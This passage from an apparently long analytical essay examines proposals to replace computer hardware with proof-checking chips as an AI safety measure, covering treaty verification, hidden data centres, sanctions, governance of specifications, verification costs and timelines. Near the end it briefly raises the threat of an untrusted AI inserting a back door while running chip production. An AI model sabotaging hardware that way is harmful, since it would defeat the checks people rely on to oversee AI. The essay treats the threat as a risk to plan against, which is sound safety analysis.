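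If it passes, the Chip Security Act will cover only chips sent abroad or transferred within foreign countries. American companies can keep millions of chips at home without any location check. That limit makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a treaty on the same terms would subject other countries to monitoring that the United States had not accepted for itself.

Chipmakers' willingness to comply also depends on whether their competitors face the same rules. Nvidia would lose far more customers if it alone had to sell chips that block some programs than if AMD, Google and Huawei had to do the same. A law covering only American firms would give Huawei a selling point, particularly with buyers who already distrust American hardware.

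### Finding hidden data centres

A government might sign an agreement and then cheat in secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, which would draw about 14 megawatts including cooling. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

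*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Satellite and infrared images can help inspectors find suspicious buildings, and companies that sell specialised data-centre equipment can say where they delivered it. Inspectors could also visit a declared data centre during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at new plants.

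According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), tracking chips from the factory looks more effective than searching for undeclared data centres. Few factories can make AI chips, and inspectors could also monitor the lithography machines those factories need. These measures would probably prevent secret production for years, unless somebody used very capable AI to develop another way of making chips. They would not locate older chips that owners had already hidden.

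To enforce a proof requirement, inspectors would have to find chips and confirm that they check proofs. A satellite image can't show whether a chip does this, so inspectors would also need attestation from the chips and would have to open some of them.

The MIRI draft would let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Until they arrived, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Nobody could empty a data centre of 10,000 chips in that time without being noticed, though someone might remove a single server before the decision. But all members of an executive council must agree to the inspection, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and by offering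 asylum to whistleblowers. A refusal would also arouse suspicion, but it wouldn't show what was in the building.

### Sanctions and force

If a country were caught cheating or refused to join, others could stop selling it chips and the machines that make them. They could then freeze its assets, deny visas to its officials and restrict trade. These measures would hurt a small country that imports all its chips, but not immediately, since its existing chips would keep working for years.

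As a last resort, the MIRI draft allows cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, and it asks members not to treat such strikes as acts of aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. As part of that campaign, the United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges, and both countries carried out air strikes in June 2025.

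Threats of military action are credible against Iran but not against a major nuclear power. No coalition is likely to bomb data centres in China or the United States, so the two countries with the most chips would have to comply voluntarily. Threats could also backfire elsewhere, because a government that expected an air strike would have a reason to scatter its chips among small, hidden sites.

Aguirre compares the long-term control of AI with the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort has kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, a considerable success. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An agreement with four such exceptions could still make an AI catastrophe much less likely, but not impossible, because under the coverage condition any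 one of the four could keep enough unchecked hardware to cause one.

### Treaty proposals and the Paris Call

Several groups have drafted treaties to limit AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with provisions modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The much more detailed MIRI draft of 2025 would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Within 120 days, members would have to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared data centre. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

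The draft treaty is less strict than a universal proof requirement in two ways. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which would need about two years to reach the training limit. People could also keep using models that are already public, because Scher and colleagues don't think anyone can stop them. The treaty would therefore permit a server running a published model, even if that one server could cause a catastrophe. Preventing this would mean controlling how people run AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

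The draft would also go further than Tegmark and Omohundro by banning research that makes AI training more efficient, because each improvement lets fewer chips do the same work. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer computers if they became dangerous, and say it would be wrong in any case.

Governments have so far agreed to nothing comparable. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States and China, which would run the MIRI treaty, did not sign, and neither did Google, which designs more AI chips than any company except Nvidia.

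Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight. Such a framework could create an inspectorate that later agreements might use. But the appeal isn't binding, and even if countries met the deadline, the world would still be far from replacing its chips.

### Who writes the specification

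Some governments might reject the proof requirement because they fear the people who would control it. A proof-checking chip enforces whatever specification it is given, so the mechanism that blocks a program for designing viruses could also block encrypted messaging, a rival company's software or an opposition party's website. The guarantee works only if every computer is covered, which would leave people with no other machine to use if the requirement were abused.

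Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable meta-contracts, which are rules, enforced by secure hardware, about how people may create or change other rules. One might require a vote before any change to the specification, and another might require every rule to comply with local law. A top-level meta-contract could express basic human values that no lower rule may violate.

A voting rule is easy to formalise. Suppose the chips accept a new specification only if at least 15 of 20 governments sign it. Nobody, including an AI, could then change the rules with 14 signatures. If each government independently has a 95% chance of approving a sensible update, the update passes more than 99.9% of the time. If all 20 had to sign, it would pass only 36% of the time, which might leave the chips without protection against a new danger. But under the 15-vote rule, the chips could enforce restrictions in five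 countries whose governments had voted against them, and a government that foresaw this might not join.

The meta-contract can prove that 15 governments signed, but not that they signed freely or understood the change. Someone also has to write the first specification and decide who gets a vote, and no earlier meta-contract governs those choices. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem, warning that technical safety won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence gains control of its government.

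A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay doubted that anyone could formalise human values well enough for such a system. Omohundro replied that people could start with precise versions of existing methods, such as voting and prediction markets, and build on them later. The commenter answered that proving a vote was counted correctly is feasible but does nothing about AI-designed bioweapons. Both points seem right. A formal amendment rule would protect against secret changes to the specification, but it can't determine what the specification should contain.

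Scher and colleagues face a similar complaint about their draft treaty, which would give governments more power over chips and researchers. They reply that building superintelligence without a treaty could concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. This is a good argument for some control over AI, but a weaker one for controlling every personal computer, since their draft leaves those alone.

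### Treaties enforced by hardware

Goldhaber and Omohundro imagine governments signing treaties that hardware would enforce. Omohundro said in the discussion that provable hardware could place joint limits on several parties. Two countries might install chips that need signatures from both to start a large training run. Neither would have to trust the other's future leaders, because a leader who changed course still couldn't start a run without the other country's signature.

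In the payoff example, this removes the option of holding out after both states have installed the chips, but it doesn't help them reach that point. While A decides whether to give up its old chips, B still has its old chips, so A faces the same choice as before. Goldhaber and Omohundro consider a pause in AI development unstable because China or another country could speed up while the United States paused. The same reasoning applies to a country that replaces its chips first.

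Replacing the chips in stages would reduce the risk. Suppose A and B each replace a twentieth of their chips at a time and inspect each other after every step. If B stops, A is only one step ahead, so it has spent 0.2 more than B instead of 4. The new chips could also wait to enforce the rule until both countries' chips had sent a signal that they were installed. But neither country would get the guarantee until the other had given up its last dangerous machine, and the last few hidden servers are the hardest to find.

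Omohundro has suggested that, even without an agreement, people could get trustworthy results from "untrusted hardware in untrusted countries" by asking for a proof along with each answer. If a foreign AI designs a bridge and proves that the design meets the engineering rules, the buyer can check the proof in their own country. This protects the buyer from a bad design, but the foreign computer can still run any other program afterward.

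Goldhaber and Omohundro expect governments to act mainly after an AI attack has done serious harm, such as bringing down a power grid, and want detailed plans ready by then. Hirshleifer offers some support for this expectation. He argues that disasters often resemble the weakest-link case, because survival may depend on everyone doing their part, and that this explains why people behave so unselfishly in them. But his examples concern people facing a common danger. If one country blamed a rival for the attack, both might decide they needed their unchecked chips more than ever.

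## How long replacement would take compared with AI progress

Even if a disaster persuaded every government to act, replacement would take years, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. In 2024 a commenter on the essay by Goldhaber and Omohundro estimated that it would take a "Manhattan project" of at least 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI to help. Omohundro replied that if AI advanced as fast as some forecasters expected, AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted that but thought most of the time would be spent changing how people work and upgrading existing infrastructure, especially physical infrastructure.

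Omohundro agreed that the human response was "the great unknown", but said programmers wouldn't have to learn formal verification. They would only have to see that it mattered and get AI to do it. Omohundro suspected this wouldn't happen on a large scale until AI had caused disasters.

### The order of the work

People would have to agree on a specification, design and verify the chip, manufacture it, pass laws and technical standards, supply software with proofs, install the new machines and retire the old ones. Some of these steps could overlap. A proof checker works with any specification written in its logic, so engineers could design the chip while governments were still arguing about the rules, and load the rules later as a signed update. Programmers could start before the chip existed by proving their software correct against a published model of the chip.

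Other steps have to wait for earlier ones. A factory needs a finished design, and few owners will give up their old machines until the new ones run the software they depend on.

Agreeing on the specification could take longest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers in December 2016 for encryption methods that could resist quantum computers, and published its first three standards in August 2024. This took nearly eight years, even though specialists could state the problem precisely at the start. Formal methods also lack a common language. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, from Galois, a company that sells verification, reports dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the programming language C and related parts of computing, so proofs from different projects can rarely be combined.

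A few sites could switch before the rest. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators could already build data centres for running AI models with formally verified key components. Because these data centres would have fixed software, few connections and restricted access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

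### AI and the cost of proofs

The operating-system kernel seL4, whose main proof dates from 2009, shows how much work verification took before AI could help. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the design, documentation, code and proof took about 25 person-years. The proof accounted for about 20 of those, including 9 spent on tools and libraries, and the team expected that proving a similar kernel would take about 6 person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long, all written by hand, and covered 7,500 lines of C. It did not cover the start-up code or the parts written in assembly language.

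Tegmark's figures from November 2025 (82% success in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean) come from much shorter programs. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and removed those that failed quality checks. For each specification, an AI model had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. A proof checker then tested the answer. The model usually had five attempts and saw the error messages after each failure. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

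The figures count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model scored 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust and 17.9% in Lean. Flawed specifications also made some of the successes less impressive. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% poorly translated the original task.

Those results are now badly out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In 2025 ARIA had already dropped a plan to put an eight-figure sum into a new organisation for proof-writing AI, because it expected general-purpose models to learn the skill anyway.

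The best comparison with seL4 is a proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they verified its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days with Anthropic's Claude Code. Two people working every day would have spent about 0.6 person-years, a tenth of what the seL4 team expected a second kernel to take. The 102 days included building the framework for the proof. The proof covers the assembly language and start-up code, and it allows for eight processor cores running at once and for power failures at any moment. One of its theorems shows that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors.

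AI has also reduced the work of keeping a proof up to date. Verifying seL4 again after one change that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed and recompiled xv6, an AI agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Vendors update their software constantly, so a proof requirement would otherwise be very hard to meet.

### What the proofs still leave to people

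Someone still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that this is a much smaller job than checking the proof, but that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed such an error. Their theorem about recovering files after a power failure assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it established nothing about recovery. The agents had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. The researchers discovered it only when they asked an agent to file away the finished projects.

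The finished proof doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, or guarantee that the computer will ever respond. It also depends on a model of the processor, and the researchers found and corrected a mistake in the official model.

Most software is far larger than xv6. The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. At that rate, Linux's roughly 40 million lines would need nearly 10 billion lines of proof. A narrower specification, such as memory safety, would need much less proof, and an AI data centre doesn't use all of Linux. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) found that industry still made limited use of verification despite several successful large projects.

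The AI models themselves are harder still, so Tegmark and Omohundro would have them write proven programs instead. In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro said that an AI that couldn't write a proven program for a dangerous task had "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A commenter thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly make AI systems cripplingly uncompetitive. Porting an operating system may soon take months, but nobody has a basis for estimating how long it would take to replace today's AI services with proven programs.

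### Factories, buyers and parliaments

AI can shorten chip design much more than chip manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how, in five weeks, one person directing AI agents on consumer subscriptions took a small processor from an empty project to a design ready for manufacture. Hickey first submitted the design on 10 August 2026 for a production run shared with other customers. The vendor expects to deliver the chips on 12 May 2027, nine months later.

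Hickey's chip was only partly verified. Of its 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, 288 came from designs checked in Lean, and AI agents wrote the rest without that guarantee. The final version has about 11,000 logic cells, while a leading AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors. A large customer wouldn't have to wait for a shared manufacturing run, but advanced chips still typically spend three months or more in the factory and then need packaging and testing.

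Existing factories could make the new chips, but adding capacity would take longer. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. AI might help plan a factory or operate its machines, but there is no evidence yet that it has cut years off building one.

Companies can build data centres quickly when they are competing to add computing power. In 2024 the AI company xAI said it had built one with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, and Omohundro also pointed to the speed at which Microsoft, Meta and Google were building theirs. Companies would have far less reason to hurry if they were replacing working chips with ones that would not run much of their existing software.

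Laws usually take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. The US Chip Security Act, a much narrower measure, was still not law 19 months after its introduction. Legislatures can act much faster after a shock. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But even if an emergency law required new chips, making them would take much longer than passing the law.

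### A rough timetable

Let D be the time needed to design and verify the chip, M the time to make the first large batch, L the time to pass the law, and R the time for the new chips to displace the old ones. If work on the chip and the law begins together, and the software is ready in time, the total is

T = max(D + M, L) + R

Suppose that a full-sized AI chip takes two years to design and verify, and that the first batch takes nine months to make, as with Hickey's chip. Suppose also that a law requiring such chips is started at the same time and takes 3.3 years to pass, as the AI Act did. The chips would be ready after 2.75 years, but replacement would not begin until the law passed. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in controls would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced work. If the new chips took as long, the whole process would take between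 7.0 and 11.2 years. Work begun in January 2027 would finish between January 2034 and early 2038.

AI that designed and proved the chip in a day wouldn't change these dates, because replacement would still have to wait for the law. If an emergency law passed in two months, replacement would be waiting for the chip instead, and faster design would help a great deal. Cutting D to five weeks would then reduce T to between 4.6 and 8.8 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for new chips to displace old ones.

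Even this timetable is optimistic, because it covers only the chips used for the most advanced work and assumes that everybody agrees on the specification by the time the law passes. The remaining old chips could last for decades without a programme to remove them. The first three steps might go faster than in these examples, but only a large increase in chip production or a willingness to do without the old machines would shorten R by much.

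### Four earlier changeovers

The table compares four earlier attempts to replace a technology that was already in use around the world.

| Changeover | Start | Progress | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 internet addresses | First specification, 1995 | Nearly half of Google's users by late 2025 | Most of the other half |
| Chip payment cards | International standard, mid-1990s | Britain by 2006; most American shops after 2015 | Magnetic stripes, which Mastercard plans to end by 2033 |
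| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals | Treaty signed, 1987 | Production of CFCs ended in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010, with small exemptions | Old refrigerators and foam; some illegal production |
| Post-quantum cryptography | NIST's call for methods, 2016 | First standards, 2024 | Most older systems; NIST's draft plan ends their approval after 2035 |

IPv6 gives the internet far more addresses than the older system, IPv4. It spread slowly because computers using only one system can't communicate directly with those using only the other. Early adopters had to run both and gained little until others joined. Network operators also let many devices share one IPv4 address, which made the change less urgent. Proof-checking chips would have a similar problem at first, when little software came with proofs. But this plan relies on the law to force adoption, which most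 governments never did for IPv6.

Payment companies got American shops to accept chip cards by changing who paid for fraud. From October 2015, the cost of fraud with a counterfeit card generally fell on whichever side, the shop or the bank, had not upgraded. The companies had announced the change four years ahead but gave petrol stations until April 2021, because new card readers for pumps were expensive to install. A similar rule could make AI companies liable for harm done on unchecked chips. This would work on businesses with something to lose, but an attacker could move to an old server, just as criminals moved to online fraud, where the chip offered no protection.

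The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. Every country eventually joined. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes became available fairly quickly, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Richer countries also paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. AI chips are also made by only a few companies, and a similar fund could pay for replacements.

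But the protocol phased out production and let people keep their old refrigerators. This was good enough because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released, so cutting production by 98% solved most of the problem. Under the coverage condition, replacing 98% of unverified computers may solve very little. Cheating was also easier to detect, because banned chemicals can be measured in the air and an unchecked server leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

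The move to post-quantum cryptography is the closest parallel to the proposal, because it also aims to replace vulnerable technology before attackers gain a new ability at an unknown date. Much of it requires only software updates, yet 19 years would pass between NIST's call for new methods and the end of approval for the old ones. In December 2026 US officials called for a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The same week NIST said it remained confident in its new standards after assessing recent AI-generated results (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026). If those results had broken the new standards, much of the work would have had to start again, and a flaw in a universal chip would cause the same problem.

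The comparison with upgrading encryption is too pessimistic about how many organisations would have to act, because millions use cryptography while five companies own most AI computing power. But it is too optimistic about how much each would gain by acting alone, because a bank that upgrades its encryption protects its own data straight away, even if other banks delay.

### When AI might get there

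Forecasts of AI progress from late 2026 disagree by more than a decade, partly because they describe different things. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

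Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Legg has used the term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave estimates for more demanding milestones. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

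The table sets these forecasts against a replacement that starts in January 2027 and takes 7.0 to 11.2 years.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Replacement would finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 (65% likely) | At least 6 to 10 years later |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 4 to 9 years later |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | 2 to 6 years earlier |

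These milestones don't mark when AI could first cause a catastrophe. Minimal AGI might be no better than an ordinary person at designing a virus, and a narrower system could become dangerous sooner. The old chips will still be in use when AI reaches human level unless Erdil's median is closer to the truth than the other two forecasts. Even on Erdil's figures, there is a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every human expert before the first large batch of new chips is likely to have displaced many old ones.

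More capable AI might speed up the rest of the replacement by running factories or building robots to install the chips. The proposal is well suited to having untrusted AI produce designs and software, because people can check the proofs. But a correct design doesn't show that the factory built it faithfully, and an untrusted AI running chip production would be in the best position to add a back door.

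Goldhaber and Omohundro's forecasts have been only partly accurate. In 2024 they reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates within about two years, and AI has at least met that expectation. They also described a hopeful scenario in which groups adapted an open model in 2025 to write verified software and chip designs, and the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". That didn't happen, although the necessary proof-writing ability now largely exists. They warned that replacing insecure hardware would be a much larger project than replacing software, and chipmakers haven't started it.

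### Whether the plan needs a pause

If Hassabis is right, replacing the chips first would mean holding AI below human level for roughly another 4 to 9 years. The work could finish without a pause if Erdil's median forecast is right and the work begins soon. Whether the plan needs a pause therefore depends mostly on which forecast is right, but waiting to find out would make a pause necessary even under Erdil's.

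A proof requirement might itself pause AI progress. The blogger Peter McCluskey, reviewing Tegmark and Omohundro's paper in 2023, guessed that if insurers demanded proofs of safety for advanced graphics processors, AI progress would stop for between 1 and 10 years. He didn't know whether the pause would end because people had found the proofs or because governments could no longer enforce the rule. He gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how the world would do so. These were one person's guesses, made before AI could prove much about real software, but they depend on coordination, which is still the plan's weak point.

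Omohundro said that pausing "would be great if it were possible". He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which he thought had started a useful discussion but hadn't slowed AI development. He expected any pause to be short, so he wanted people to use it to build the pieces of provable safety. One commenter replied that even an unstable pause would help, because fewer people would be working on dangerous AI even if the United States stopped alone. Another commenter had objected that provably correct vote counting does nothing about bioweapons, and didn't see how such a limited plan could be an alternative to pausing. Omohundro answered that it was only the first stage.

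Both commenters have a point, because the early stages of the plan are useful but don't protect against an AI that arrives before the later ones. Omohundro also suggested that upheaval might slow AI even if nobody chose to pause it, because data centres and chip factories would be likely targets in a war. But the replacement chips would have to come from the same factories, so damage to them would delay the replacement too.

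Pausing the training of more powerful AI would set the plan back less now than it would have in 2023, when AI could not yet write proofs in the large numbers the plan needs. The xv6 project suggests that existing models can do much of that work, so developers could use them during a pause to verify operating systems, drivers and chip designs. They might still need better AI to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code, and a pause would delay that.

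Governments could also start a pause much sooner than they could finish replacing the hardware. The MIRI draft treaty sets a 120-day deadline for moving large groups of chips into declared data centres, which wouldn't require any new chips. But the pause would have to last until the replacement was complete, and each year better training methods would make the pause easier to break.
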